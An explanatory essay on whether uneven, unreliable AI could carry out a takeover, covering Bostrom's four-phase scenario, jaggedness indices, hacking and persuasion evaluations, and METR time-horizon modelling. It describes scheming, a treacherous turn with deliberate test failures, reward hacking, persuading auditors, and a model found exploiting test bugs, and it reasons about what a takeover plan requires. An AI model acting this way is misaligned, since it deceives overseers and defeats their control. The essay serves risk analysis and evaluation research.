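# Uneven and unreliable AI systems: what they change in AI takeover scenarios

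## The uniformly superior AI of the classic takeover scenario

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility for decades, for most of that time picturing a system better than people at everything that matters, including science, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Companies have since built AI that beats specialists at some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy, and sometimes fails at tasks it has done before. Whether a takeover by such AI is possible depends on which parts of the older scenario require a uniformly superior system.

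*Takeover* implies permanence. An AI that controls the power grid, the armed forces and its own off switch, and can keep control of them, has taken over. Locking its operators out of a data centre for an afternoon would not count. *Loss of control* is broader and means that AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. This can happen without a plan. Copies of an agent that kept running on untraceable rented servers would qualify, even if all they did was pay for the servers.

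*Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a hypothetical AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. *Scheming* means hiding misaligned aims from overseers to pursue them later, for instance by giving evaluators the answers they hope for until testing ends. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers wanted to measure. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes is reward hacking, but it may have no hidden long-term aim.

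### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known version of the classic takeover scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a short university reconstruction of the book's argument, bases the case on three premises. First, a superintelligence that grew out of a self-improving AI could take control of any resource on Earth. Second, we could infer little about its final goals from its intelligence, because high ability can go with almost any goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Third, it would have reason to acquire resources whatever its goals were, because resources help with nearly everything (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Unevenness and unreliability bear mainly on the first premise.

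Bostrom calls sufficient means a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He thought self-improvement could produce such a lead quickly. In his model, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of further progress. If the difficulty is a constant k and the AI supplies all the effort, so that the effort equals its intelligence, I, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially.

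With growth of that kind, a modest head start can become an overwhelming one. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom offered the numbers as an illustration and acknowledged that slower progress could leave several projects at the same level.

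The equation represents intelligence as a single variable, I, so it is unclear what value to assign to an AI that writes excellent code but cannot work out which experiment to run next.

To describe what a superintelligence could do, Bostrom himself replaced the single intelligence score with a list of six strategically important tasks, and called outstanding skill at any of them a "cognitive superpower". He remarked that nobody could work out what a future AI could achieve from learning that it had an IQ of 6,455.

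| Superpower | What it covers | What it offers an AI seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research into better cognition | A way to raise its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Progress towards distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, sway over states and organisations |
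| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Funds for influence, services and hardware |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was only better than the best human hacker would not qualify.

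A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. Bostrom also considered lopsided systems, such as an engineering AI that designs molecular machinery brilliantly and can do little else. He thought a young self-improving AI might well resemble the stereotype of a nerd, strong in mathematics and programming but weak with people. He did not expect this second kind of system to stay lopsided, because with enough skill at intelligence amplification it could build whatever abilities it lacked, including political acumen. That one superpower would put the other five within what he called its "indirect reach". A system with the strategising superpower might also gain the others by arranging to become the project that human researchers focus on improving.

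So Bostrom argued for uniform superiority rather than assuming it. His argument requires that an otherwise weak system can excel at amplification, and one of his own remarks counts against this. He said that the engineering AI might need a wide range of other faculties to interpret requests, deal with unforeseen bugs, and procure materials. AI research involves many similar tasks. If they require broad competence, a system's abilities must already be fairly even before it can amplify itself into being superior at everything.

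Others attacked the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom started from the observation that human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other animals, yet gave our species its dominant position. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, answered that brains grew much more before humans appeared, and that this growth brought no comparable power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us only what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection weakens the analogy with evolution more than the argument from the table of skills, because an AI that really could out-plan and out-hack the rest of civilisation would be powerful whatever the history of the brain.

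### Three jobs

Bostrom described the takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that initially depends on them for most of its progress. Second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, rapidly improves itself and gains the superpowers it lacked. Third, it secretly works out a long-term plan and gathers money, computing power and human helpers while hiding its aims. Fourth, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by attacking humanity with a weapon it has invented. Bostrom warned readers not to focus too much on the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human author could.

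Uniform superiority did three jobs in this story.

In the classic takeover scenario, the AI is good at everything the plan requires. It gets out of confinement by hacking or persuasion, earns the money for what it needs, develops a weapon through research, and coordinates these steps through strategic planning. Bostrom also included a scenario that requires less, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In it, the AI solves a research problem in biology that no human has solved, and leaves the physical work to commercial laboratories and a duped accomplice. Bostrom judged that everything except the research was within human ability. The classic literature therefore already contained a takeover by an AI that was superior in only one field. But that AI still had to be about as competent as a person at everything else, and a system with deep gaps in its abilities might not be.

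Uniform superiority also made the execution dependable, because a mind far more capable than a task requires will succeed at it nearly every time. Bostrom ruled out any plan so poor that people today could foresee its failure. He expected a superintelligence to suffer less from the confusion and uncertainty that deter human conspirators, and he noted that a single unified agent has no disgruntled members who might inform on it. The AI in this scenario does not forget in month eight what it was doing in month three, misread a message from an accomplice, or record as finished a task that it never began.

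The classic scenario also assumes a patient AI. In Bostrom's version, the AI hides its growing abilities during a secret phase, deliberately failing some of the harder tests and behaving well until humans can no longer stop it. He called the moment it changes course the "treacherous turn". The AI waits because it accurately judges that it is too weak now, expects to be stronger later, and can keep up the pretence until then. It doesn't wait out of timidity. Bostrom observed that people seldom stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might lack that reluctance and be more willing than a human to take a risky course with some chance of world control. An AI with the same appetite for risk but worse judgement could act too soon.

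### The jagged frontier

The usual word for AI that is not uniformly superior, "jagged", came from management research. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants had to develop a new product and plan its launch, in 18 subtasks that suited the model. Others had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, because the right answer required checking a spreadsheet against interviews.

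*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a later summary of the study, reports that on the product task, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, took 25.1% less time and produced results of 40% higher quality. On the business case, they did worse than colleagues without AI: 84.5% of the unaided consultants got the right answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. Because the study measured people using a model, the loss combines the model's errors with the consultants' failure to catch them. The figures matter less here than the pattern, which the version published in *Organization Science* in 2026 calls a "jagged technology frontier", where AI help improves some tasks and worsens others within the same kind of work and at apparently the same level of difficulty.

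Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea better known with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which describes the model rather than the worker who uses it. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, collected examples in a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. In one, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, asked buyers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Toner argues that AI can still be very disruptive and risky even if it stays uneven.

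The observation is older than the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with seemingly basic ones, and that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with perception. People are uneven too, of course. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore define jaggedness by comparison with a human population. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

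z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means the model performs two standard deviations above the average person or the average expert, depending on which comparison the evaluator chooses. A suggested cap on z, such as 3 in either direction, keeps one extreme result from outweighing the others. The "jaggedness index" J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks.

In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both, scoring 2.29 and 0.47, and was also more even, with a J of 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model's whole profile, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to demonstrate the method. The definition is still useful for describing Bostrom's mature superintelligence. It has the highest possible average,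 and its J is zero because it is equally far above people at every task.

The index uses a model's score on each task, so it measures unevenness, or variation across tasks. It does not measure unreliability, where a model solves a problem on one attempt and fails the same problem on the next, with nothing changed in between. An AI could be unreliable even with a perfectly smooth profile.

Unevenness and unreliability threaten different parts of Bostrom's story. An uneven AI could lack the ability to carry out a step of the plan, unless people or other software make up for the gap. An unreliable AI could have every ability on the list and still fail in the execution. Patience requires an AI with neither defect, since one that misjudges its own strength may act early, and one that sometimes drops its pretence may give itself away. The question is which of the three jobs still get done with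 an uneven, unreliable AI, and how much harm can follow when one does not.

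## Where current systems are strong and where they are weak

A takeover might require much less than the superpowers Bostrom describes, so human experts are a more useful comparison. Relative to human experts, AI systems in late 2026 are strongest at hacking and written persuasion. They are weakest when a task is long, when nobody has defined a good result, or when new information keeps arriving.

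### Hacking and persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a practice network, or "range", on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later saved version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck. It matters more that the model finished at all, because a 32-step attack can fail at many points. A real network might be harder to attack, since its staff could notice and respond.

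The evidence on persuasion comes from a much larger sample. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments at AISI and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

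The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

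The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its answers. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

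In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

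An AI with this skill could sway many strangers a little, at least for a while. Bostrom's scenario also calls for accomplices who would take real risks for the AI over weeks or months, and a donation of less than a pound is poor evidence of whether an AI could persuade people to do that. Toner similarly distinguishes building a relationship with one person by text, which AI can already do, from handling a video call full of people with conflicting interests as well as an experienced executive would. But Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, who already read a great deal of AI-written text as part of their job.

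### Research and office work

Bostrom's scenario begins when AI becomes better than people at designing AI, so research ability is especially important. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this ability with the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and full access to the web. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

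The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People intervened only to patch the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the human researchers', but dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets, some of which were made up for the tests. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Neither agent fundamentally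 changed its approach after the first ten hours.

The experiment also provides some evidence about strategising, although Kirgis and colleagues did not design it for that. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it and they could see the balance. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

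Two questions are too few to support broad conclusions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have favoured their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with different agent software and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures, so they are probably not specific to one model or one piece of software. Better models have since been released, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer ones. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this way. Some of it consists of improving a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at that in several tests. Morris and colleagues add that engineering slows much machine-learning research, so an AI with excellent code and poor ideas could still speed up the people it works for. The rejected papers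 are therefore stronger evidence against an AI improving itself alone than against humans and AI making fast progress together.

Much of the work in a takeover plan would be more routine than research. It would include opening accounts, filling in forms, moving money and keeping up with correspondence. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests this kind of work with 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, picking the right receipts out of emails and bank records, reacting to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

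Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score when the benchmark came out in June 2026, completing 20.6% of the tasks. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. With credit for partly finished work, the model scored 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could mostly operate the software, but they forgot conditions in their instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke more than 300 computer tasks into about 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents went wrong, and found that misplaced clicks still caused some of the failures. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on *OSWorld-Pro*.

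Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* have risen since June, but the newer ones cannot be compared cleanly. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of tasks fully completed. Anthropic reported that figure itself, after modifying both the tasks and the grading. Simular AI, which helped create the benchmark, reports 28.25% for its own system. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit and covers only some of the tasks, so it is more comparable to 54.8% than to 20.6%. Long computer tasks remained a weakness in late November, when researchers released a benchmark that spans Windows, phones and other platforms. According to *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026), they found agents well behind people.

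AI does better when it is given all the material it needs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was tested on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Carrying out a plan over months also requires memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5 at zero on storing new information from experience, the same score it gave GPT-4.

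| Ability | Date | System | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hacking | May 2026 | Newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts | UK AI Security Institute |
| Persuasion by text | June 2026, since revised | Models from several companies | Moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues |
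| Open-ended AI research | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Did all the engineering; papers scored 2/6 and 1/6 | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Long computer tasks | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Completed 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Long computer tasks, modified | Task set of August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Completed 41.7% (self-reported) | Steel.dev |
| Analysing documents | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Right five times out of five on 62.5% of questions (self-reported) | IBTimes UK |
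| Storing new memories | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 0 points out of 10 | Hendrycks and colleagues |

### How an average can hide a dangerous peak

The rows of this table come from tests with different scales and different human opponents, so they can't be combined into a measure of unevenness. Such a measure requires a common list of abilities. Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness index compares a model with a human population, describe three kinds of list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks people actually use AI for. Cognitive lists are short and have a basis in psychology, but high scores on them may be a poor guide to performance on real work. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret, though it can run to thousands of entries. The tasks people use AI for change constantly and can be observed only once people are using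 the model.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad cognitive abilities, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
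|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, and their totals matter less than how their scores vary across areas. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the total, since an AI could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they let points for speed make up for a complete lack of memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores differently, on the principle that an extreme deficit in one area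 usually impairs the whole. How much this changes the total depends on the formula. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

Such corrections lower the score of a system with a deep gap. They help judge whether an AI is generally intelligent, but a safety assessment also has to catch a system that is mediocre overall and extremely good at one dangerous thing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or one able to carry out cyber campaigns against power grids and banks, could arrive before AGI.

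The ten scores leave out specialised professional skills such as hacking. They also stop at the level of a highly proficient adult, so GPT-5's 10 for mathematics would be the same even if it were the best mathematician in the world.

The jaggedness index similarly fails to show whether a system has a dangerous skill. Suppose a system is one standard deviation worse than the average person at nine tasks and so good at the tenth, breaking into computers, that its score reaches the suggested cap of 3. Its average is −0.6, slightly below an ordinary person's, and its jaggedness index is 1.2, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Reversing every sign produces a system that is good at nine tasks and terrible at hacking, but has the same index. Only the full profile, with hacking included and no cap on the score, would show which system is the dangerous one.

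Both methods also leave out most of what happens when a model acts on its own. *A Definition of AGI* includes planning as a small part of reasoning, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and does not settle whether good answers to prompts are enough. Developers often compensate for a model's missing memory by giving it long records of earlier work, and for its unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues calculate their index for the model alone, but suggest also measuring the model with its tools. The measurement with tools is the relevant one for a takeover, since an AI trying to seize power would use whatever tools it had.

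Morris and colleagues think unevenness could make AI systems either safer or more dangerous. A specialist that cannot carry out a plan across several fields still depends on people, so it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an equally strong generalist. But a system with superhuman coding skills and little grasp of context could do great damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. They recommend watching both a model's peak abilities and its "floor", the general level below which its abilities do not fall. In their view, a rising floor makes new peaks more likely and helps a model combine skills, as a complex attack would require. They present these ideas as hypotheses and call for research to test them. They also note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment written for governments, alluded to AI's uneven abilities and asked for broader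 evaluations.

### Unable, or only sometimes able

A low score can mean that a system cannot do a task or that it succeeds only some of the time. GPT-5's zero for storing memories is the first kind of weakness. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten are the second kind, because the model could complete the attack but usually didn't.

Most benchmarks don't make clear whether a model always fails on the same questions or sometimes fails on any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on document analysis, counting only questions it answered correctly in all five attempts. Two kinds of model could get this score. One always gets the same 62.5% of questions right and the rest wrong. The other has no fixed gaps, but each answer has only a 91% chance of being correct, so no particular answer can be relied on (0.91 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.62). To tell them apart, an evaluator would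 need to know how often the model succeeded on the questions it did not answer correctly all five times.

A single run per task provides even less information. Reynolds criticizes *A Definition of AGI* for testing each system only once. The 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* is ambiguous in the same way, because a second run might complete the same fifth of the tasks or a partly different fifth. The longest tasks look more like a real limit, because no model in XLANG Lab's comparison by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The failures in research also look more like a missing ability than bad luck, because they recurred on two questions and with two models, although Kirgis and colleagues had only five runs, including two pilots.

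Repeated attempts can make up for an AI's unreliability at a task, but not for an ability it lacks. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. An AI that can attack quietly and repeatedly may therefore not need to be reliable at hacking. Repetition helps less if the first failure alerts the defenders, and not at all if a step allows only one attempt, such as winning over a guard who would report a failed attempt.

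## How errors build up over a long task

An AI can be good at every step of a plan and still be very unlikely to finish it. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability q, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is qⁿ. An AI that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. It will finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

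The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate per step from the success rate of the whole task. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step practice attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version completed it in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. A gain of about two percentage points on each step would therefore be enough to double the success rate of the whole attack.

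*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a task an AI can manage. If q is the AI's accuracy per step and s is the required success rate, the number of steps it can complete is ln(s)/ln(q). At 99% accuracy per step, an AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% this rises to 693. That improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps, so short tests can make progress appear to be slowing down when the length of feasible tasks is growing quickly.

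### From steps to hours

Few real tasks are divided into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

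The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between the length of a task and the chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it is how radioactive atoms decay. If h is the 50% time horizon, then

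P(success at length t) = 2^(−t/h)

so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Suppose the agent's 50% horizon, h, is 16 hours, which is about the most that METR's tests can reliably measure. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is about 5.2 hours for 80% reliability and 14 minutes for 99%. An operation that would take a person 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, is ten half-lives long, so the agent would complete it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

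On this model, an AI that has a 50% chance of completing two days of skilled work has almost no chance of completing a month of it. It would need a horizon ten times as long to have a 50% chance at the 160-hour operation, and a horizon of nearly 500 hours to have an 80% chance.

### METR's record

METR's results can be used to check Ord's model, because METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, much shorter than the minimum of 5 hours 9 minutes that a constant hazard would give. The 80% horizons of several earlier models, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file, are also shorter than a constant hazard would give.

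| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 1 h 35 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 1 h 54 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3 h 52 min | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The mismatch suggests that success falls off more gradually with task length than Ord's formula implies. Agents fail more of the short tasks than they would if the hazard were constant, so they should succeed at more of the very long ones.

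Exactly how much more depends on the curve. METR uses a logistic curve, P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where a smaller β means a gentler decline. The Weibull curve from survival analysis, P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), is another option, and it is the same as Ord's formula when k is 1. The table below compares the two curves for Mythos Preview, with the 50% horizon set to exactly 16 hours and each curve fitted to the reported 80% horizon.

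| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 1 in 1,024 |
| Weibull (k = 0.69) | 3 h 6 min | 2 min | 1 in 30 |
| Logistic (β = 0.84) | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 1 in 8 |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree at both points METR reported, but one gives the long operation a probability of success almost four times as high as the other. All three are extrapolations, since METR has no tasks near 160 hours.

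METR has little data even on tasks that take a full working day. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that it had no task longer than 30 hours, and that only about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

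The 80% horizons are also less independent than they look, because METR reads them off the same curve as the 50% horizons. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A correction of that size would close the gap between Ord's model and Mythos Preview's result, and most of the gap for Opus 4.6.

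Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that doing so would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. METR also warns that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. An operation that mixed programming with clicking through websites would therefore not have a single horizon.

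METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks were used.

Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

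It isn't obvious whether shortcuts should count as failures when judging what an AI could do in a takeover scenario. An AI trying to seize power would have no reason to respect the rules of a task, so counting every shortcut as a failure could understate its abilities. But some of the shortcuts consisted of finding answers that the testers had hidden, and a real operation would have no such answers to find, so counting those shortcuts as successes could overstate its abilities.

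METR has since revised its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models were weaker where the work called for judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its internal work show AI managing far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

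### Does an agent become safer from failure as it goes on?

The gentle decline in success could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) concluded that the failure rate does fall, after fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. The curves' shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model, which means that the hazard, or failure rate, falls over time. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Hamilton took this difference as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors.

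Ord had noticed something similar in the human data. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently an arithmetical slip), but they succeeded on more than 20%. After seeing Hamilton's results, Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents succeed more often on long tasks and less often on short ones than he had suggested. He added that the data could not show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve fits better, which leaves the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

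Ord had mentioned another explanation in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. The agent's hazard stays constant during each task. It completes 72% of four-hour tasks and 25% of forty-hour tasks, and almost all of its successes at forty hours are on easy tasks. Someone who assumed that every task had the same constant hazard would have predicted, from the four-hour result, a success rate of less than 4% at forty hours, and might wrongly conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it goes on.

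*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot rule this out. If a logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task could have produced the curve, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. Every model in the table of horizons meets this condition except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which just misses it.

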